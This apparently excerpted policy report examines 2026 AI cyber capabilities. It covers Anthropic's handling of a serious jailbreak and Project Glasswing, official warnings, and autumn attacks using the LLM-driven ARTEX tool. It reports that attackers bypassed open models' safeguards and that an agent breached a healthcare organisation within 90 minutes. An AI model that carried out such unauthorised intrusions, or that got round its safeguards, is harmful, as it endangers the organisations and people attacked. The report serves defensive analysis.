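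Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

The order also hurt defenders. Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and those not among the US organisations cleared on 26 June lost it for longer. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which should have reduced the harm.

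A government needs some power to stop an unsafe release, and Anthropic agrees, provided that the process is transparent and set out in law. In June, there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily others could learn the technique. A method that exposed only what weaker models could already do would score low on the first measure.

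### Whether Glasswing could work for biology

SecureBio called Glasswing "an ad hoc success" that worked because one company chose to act responsibly, without a lasting system for testing models and coordinating defenders. During the later Fable 5 episode, officials improvised through informal conversations. SecureBio expects them to do worse if a model makes a comparable leap in biology, where the danger is harder to measure and pathogens can spread by themselves.

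The argument is largely right about who made the decision. US officials were involved from the start and influenced who got access, but no law required Anthropic to hold the model back or tell anyone about it. By November, vetted security teams and life scientists could apply for access to the latest Mythos model through standing programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The programmes make access less ad hoc, though Anthropic still runs them.

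Glasswing can be called a success only with qualifications. It led to the discovery of thousands of flaws, some of which were fixed very quickly, but most of the reported open-source flaws still had no known fix seven months later, and outsiders gained access to the model on its first day.

SecureBio is also right that biology lacks a clear moment of alarm. In April, officials could see that a model had found flaws in systems they relied on. A model with greater biological capability might score only somewhat higher on tests like those in SecureBio's capability index, and experts would disagree about what that meant for someone in a laboratory. Health agencies might still have more time to react than cyber defenders did, but the United States had cut many of the staff who would have to respond.

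SecureBio wants proper model access for independent testers, standard tests that allow comparisons between developers, and checks on who can use models' advanced biological abilities. It suggests protecting developers from some legal liability if they submit to testing and act on the results. Virginia has already ordered a study of a voluntary scheme in which expert bodies would certify models. SecureBio is a testing organisation and could gain from such policies, but they address a real weakness, since officials in June had to judge Fable 5's safeguards in days. SecureBio acknowledges that governments would still have to decide who declares that a model has crossed a threshold and what happens next.

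Better testing would give health agencies an earlier warning, but early access to the model would help them less than it helped software companies. Mythos Preview could find a flaw, help write the repair and check that it worked, and the maintainer could then send the fix to every user. A model that identified a dangerous change to a virus might also suggest a vaccine, but scientists would still have to test it on people, factories would have to make it and clinics would have to give it to millions. NTI judged biological weaknesses "drastically harder to patch" than those in software.

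The usual rules for disclosing software flaws would not work for biology either. A software researcher can publish the details of a flaw after 90 days because most users should have the fix by then. Ninety days after someone finds a way to make a pathogen more dangerous, the public would probably be no better protected, and publishing the method would help attackers.

The closest biological equivalent to a Glasswing partner is a DNA supplier. It could use a restricted model to design orders that might evade its screening, then update its software before the model's public release. That would be worth doing, despite the limits of screening. Vaccine developers and laboratories that design diagnostic tests could also get a head start on their research.

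Anthropic also issued a biological warning with Fable 5. It was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about weapons was enough, partly because well-resourced attackers might use the model for dangerous research. In one test, models of this class outperformed specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. It planned to give a small number of researchers fuller access so they could develop treatments faster, whereas Glasswing's partners had received Mythos Preview to repair the systems it could attack.

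## June to December 2026: official cyber warnings, defenders' preparations and rising attacks

On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned organisations that advanced AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which the US National Security Agency published. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre later reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, which showed that the agencies were right about the timescale.

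### From developers' forecasts to an official warning

The agencies named no AI developer or model, so the evidence that they were responding to the companies' warnings is circumstantial, though still fairly strong. New Zealand's agency had cited Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview in its April guidance, and Britain's had told organisations in May to expect a wave of patches. On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and the agencies published a similar timescale 20 days later.

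Before OpenAI's first cyber forecast, the NCSC had already judged, in an assessment of the period to 2027, that the spread of AI tools was highly likely to help a wider range of state and non-state actors break into systems. The main change in 2026 was how soon officials expected this to matter.

The agencies gave no evidence for their timescale. Their statement contains no data, incidents or test results, and CyberScoop noted that it did not specifically cite secret sources either. CyberScoop also reported that the agencies expected abilities like those of Claude Fable 5 to become broadly available within the year, which is more precise than anything in the statement. Intelligence agencies often have good reasons to withhold what they know, but the statement gave any company that had doubted Anthropic's and OpenAI's forecasts no new way to check them. The warning did come from bodies that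 do not sell AI models, and it was written for boards and executives as well as technical staff.

The agencies asked organisations to do five things:

1. Cut unnecessary access and internet connections, and isolate systems that do not need them.
2. Install security updates faster.
3. Deal with old systems that their suppliers no longer support.
4. Limit who can reach critical systems, and require strong authentication.
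5. Test their plans for responding to a breach, on the assumption that one will happen.

The agencies acknowledged that these actions "are not new, but are now urgent". Their statement created no legal duties and set no targets, such as a maximum number of days for installing a critical update, so a board that agreed with all five points in June could not use them to judge later whether its company had done enough.

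### The letter of 27 August

The companies repeated the warning on 27 August in an open letter, which OpenAI published as *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) reported that the signatories included banks, insurers and security vendors. OpenAI had announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for its Astra model, and it confirmed that level on 1 September.

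The signatories expected AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months", but gave no specific date. They set no deadlines for action and committed no money. They asked AI companies for "significant funding" and asked governments to pay for the defence of essential services, but named no sums.

The letter was clearer than the June statement about who should do what. The signatories asked every organisation to treat cyber defence with the urgency of a major incident and to fix its most dangerous weaknesses first. They recommended other protections where an update might interrupt an essential service. They asked security companies to test defences continuously and help operators install them, and asked governments to share intelligence and coordinate the response to attacks. They suggested measuring progress by how many organisations are protected,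 how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. But the letter gave no starting figures or targets, so nobody can use those measures to hold the signatories to account.

Many of the signatories sell AI models or security products, and the letter recommends buying more of both. The advice may still be sound, because Mythos Preview had already found thousands of real flaws, but it came late. The FBI has since found that attackers were using one AI hacking tool by August, the month the companies told others to prepare.

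### Measures of preparation

The clearest change was that software makers fixed more flaws. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that they had issued patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning. In November, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than 1,000 in a month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

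The June statement probably did not cause this, because Epoch AI's figures show that recorded vulnerabilities had already risen steeply by May. AI tools were finding more flaws, partly through Project Glasswing, and software makers had to fix them. The figures cover only the makers' work and do not show how quickly hospitals or banks installed the patches.

Surveys of security teams could help fill that gap. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 1,500 cyber professionals and reported that 87% were seeing more AI-driven threats and that few felt ready to stop them. Darktrace is a security company that sells defences against such threats, so it benefits from a worrying answer. How ready people feel is also a poor substitute for measuring how quickly they patch. Darktrace published the results on 28 April, eight weeks before the Five Eyes statement, so they can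 serve only as a baseline. The survey is annual, and the next one could show a change if Darktrace asks the same questions.

The British government also spent money, though much of it for reasons other than AI. It announced a £90 million package for cyber defence at a conference before the June statement. Horne told the conference that most nationally significant incidents now came from hostile governments, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). In July, the NCSC and the science ministry launched Cyber Shield, a project to build national defences that use advanced AI. Futurescot reported that the project followed a warning in May from the head of GCHQ, the intelligence agency to which the NCSC belongs. Cyber Shield responds more directly to AI, but a national system that officials began building in July could hardly have protected many organisations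 by September.

Trusted access gave only a few defenders a head start. Project Glasswing had about 200 partners by June. In the August letter, the companies that run such programmes asked governments to speed up the programmes' expansion, especially for suppliers of critical infrastructure. They also wanted hospitals, water utilities and local governments to get hands-on help, which suggests they knew access to a model alone was not enough.

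David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that even well-staffed defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can, and predicted that AI-enabled attacks would grow as a result. He thought ideas for defences that run themselves were still too immature to rely on. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a victim's server, whereas a hospital could harm patients by letting a defensive agent disconnect the wrong machine.

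Faster patching also carries risks. In November, a series of failures hit Microsoft 365, several large US banks and air traffic across the country. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reported that no evidence had emerged linking them to ARTEX, an AI hacking tool, and that companies had traced several to technical problems. A week later, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that widespread patching of flaws found by AI appeared to be a partial cause of the outages then worrying US policymakers. If so, defenders' preparations caused some of that autumn's disruption.

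### The attacks of autumn 2026

ARTEX is a free program that uses a language model to carry out penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarises a report by The Hacker News, ARTEX was released in July, and within weeks attackers were using it on systems without the owners' permission.

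In an alert on 13 November, the FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill attack many targets at once. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted the alert, which said attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in fields including finance, government, energy and healthcare. Some went from choosing a target to controlling privileged accounts in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

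ARTEX's developer withdrew it in October, but copies and a commercial version remained available. According to ThreatRoundup, a search of internet data to late November found 8,427 exposed control panels for the program, 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the total doesn't measure the number of attackers. The increase after the withdrawal shows that a developer can do little once others have copied the software.

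On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, by three of its officials, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but gave no figures. Victims in several sectors had reported incidents ranging from outages to compromised systems. ARTEX was the tool attracting the most attention.

Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, released figures on reports of unauthorised access. Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* (2026) includes most of these figures.

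| Period | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to June 2026 | 514 | 5.6 |
| July 2026 | 212 | 6.8 |
| August 2026 | 235 | 7.6 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about five times September's. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) noted that the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true number was probably higher. However, the 830 reports may reflect fewer separate attacks. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) explained that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its customers, and that such cases are becoming more common. Companies must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, so the dates show when they noticed an intrusion, which may have begun much earlier.

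It is also uncertain how many of these attacks involved AI. Nippon.com wrote that people think AI tools helped with many of them, but the regulator's counts do not separate out AI-assisted attacks. The figures are good evidence that attacks on Japanese companies surged, but much weaker evidence of why.

Japan's government reacted quickly to the breaches. On 30 October, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara promised a package of emergency measures. By then, the national cybersecurity office had set up a web page on responding to attacks. Kihara's promise came two weeks after the period the figures cover and four months after the Five Eyes statement, which Japan had not signed.

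US agencies confirmed in December that attackers had reached government systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had signed the June statement, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) extended the bureau's warning about ARTEX to all such tools ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The FBI described "a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks and said the campaigns dated back to at least October, but it did not name any victims or give a total.

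The British accounts of when attacks rose are not fully consistent. On 22 September and again on 3 November, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in patches. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise to September. The agency may have recognised the pattern only after enough victims had come forward. The statements may also be about different things, because Martin's reports compared attacks with the number of newly discovered flaws, while the attackers the NCSC described were using old ones.

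### What open-weight models contributed

Attackers have to connect a program like ARTEX to a language model before it can do anything. The NCSC attributed the new speed and low cost of attacks to such programs "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to commercial models without the developers' permission. Open-weight models therefore contributed to the attacks, but the NCSC did not estimate how much, and some attackers were using closed models whose developers had tried to control access.

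Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which tracks dozens of groups that leave decisions to AI, said that attackers could get good results from open models such as China's DeepSeek. "These are older models, the safeguards are easy to overcome," he told a conference in November. Johnson reported that one attacker told an AI agent to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina and gave it few other instructions. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a common type of flaw. Much of the improvement came from the software around the model, which keeps the model on task, manages its memory and decides when to involve a person.

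Counting to 1 September, the start of the rise that the NCSC described, the main warnings gave defenders very different amounts of time.

| Warning | Days before 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's first forecast of High cyber capability, 18 November 2025 | 287 |
| Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 147 |
| Five Eyes statement, 22 June 2026 | 71 |
| Open letter, 27 August 2026 | 5 |

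Attackers were therefore using open models noticeably more often about nine and a half months after OpenAI's first warning, or a month sooner by the FBI's dating of ARTEX. This measures when attackers adopted the models and is weak evidence of when open models caught up with closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate that open models lag by four to seven months in cybersecurity is a better guide to that. If that lag held, open models would have matched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High, between early June and early September 2026, and Mythos Preview between early August and early November.

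These dates make it plausible that some attackers had an open model of High capability by the autumn, though Loui's account suggests that many managed without one. Anthropic forecast in June that rival models like Mythos would arrive in December at the earliest. A security team that took that month as its deadline would have been at least three months late. The forecast may still prove right about the models, but it was a weak guide for defenders because attackers could do a great deal of damage without models that capable.

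OpenAI had described High capability in two ways: the Preparedness Framework emphasized scale, while the December 2025 post emphasized stealthy, complex intrusions. The autumn's attacks fitted the framework's description much better, since the attackers mostly used familiar methods against many more targets. A company that had planned around the framework was therefore better prepared than one that had planned around the post.

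### Old weaknesses and good practice

The NCSC officials wrote that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" the agency had seen (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). They gave mundane examples, such as a forgotten access key or an unprotected connection between two programs, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an AI agent can find in minutes.

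Defenders therefore could have stopped most of these attacks without a restricted model or secret intelligence. The five actions in the June statement would have covered the weaknesses the NCSC described. The developers' warnings added little to what a competent security team already knew about what to fix, and could only have changed how quickly the team fixed it.

But preventing any one of these attacks is easier than preventing all of them. Suppose a company has secured all but five of the 1,000 systems and accounts that outsiders can reach, which is good by most standards. A human attacker with time to try 50 at random has about a 23% chance of hitting at least one of the five, while an AI agent that tries all 1,000 will hit all five. Officials who say that good practice would have stopped an attack are asking for practice with almost no gaps, which few large organisations have ever managed.

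The NCSC could also judge only the attacks it knew about. Its officials noted that current tools make a lot of noise on a network and so are easy to detect, but warned that later ones might be stealthier. Any quieter attackers are less likely to be in the agency's sample and may have used methods that good practice would not have stopped.

The reassurance may not last long. On 1 December, a week after that post, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk because two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the test had no planted flaw, which removes one of the main reasons for discounting such results. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up" and advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours.

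### What defenders had time to do

Some of the unfinished work was a failure to prepare. Between the June statement and September, most organisations could have cancelled forgotten access keys, disconnected systems that did not need to be online and installed available updates. These jobs take days or weeks, and officials had recommended them for years. Organisations that did not do them had usually been neglecting them since long before the AI companies' warnings.

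Other work could not have been finished in 71 days. Replacing an old hospital system takes a budget, a supplier and months of testing. In November, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known fix for organisations to install. Automated defences of the kind Chismon discussed were not ready for sale.

How much an organisation had time to do depended on which warning it acted on. An organisation that began in November 2025, when OpenAI made its first forecast, had at least one annual budget to work with and could have replaced some old systems by September 2026. But the forecast was so vague that hardly any organisation had a good reason to begin then. By the time governments repeated the warning in plain language, organisations had time only for the quicker jobs.

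In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and called for urgent investment. The signatories of the August letter also accepted that security teams in critical infrastructure had long lacked resources. A water company with two IT staff, for example, may have known in June what to do but been unable to do it. Another warning would not have helped, and whoever set the company's budget in earlier years would be partly to blame for its failure.

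Limiting the damage was more achievable than closing every gap. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI advised organisations in December to automate basic containment, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, and to have staff review the decision afterwards. This is simpler than the autonomous AI defences that Chismon distrusted, because the organisation decides in advance which systems it can safely cut off. It also works well against attackers who are fast but easy to notice. A hospital that could not replace its old machines by September could still have worked out over the summer how to disconnect them without endangering patients.
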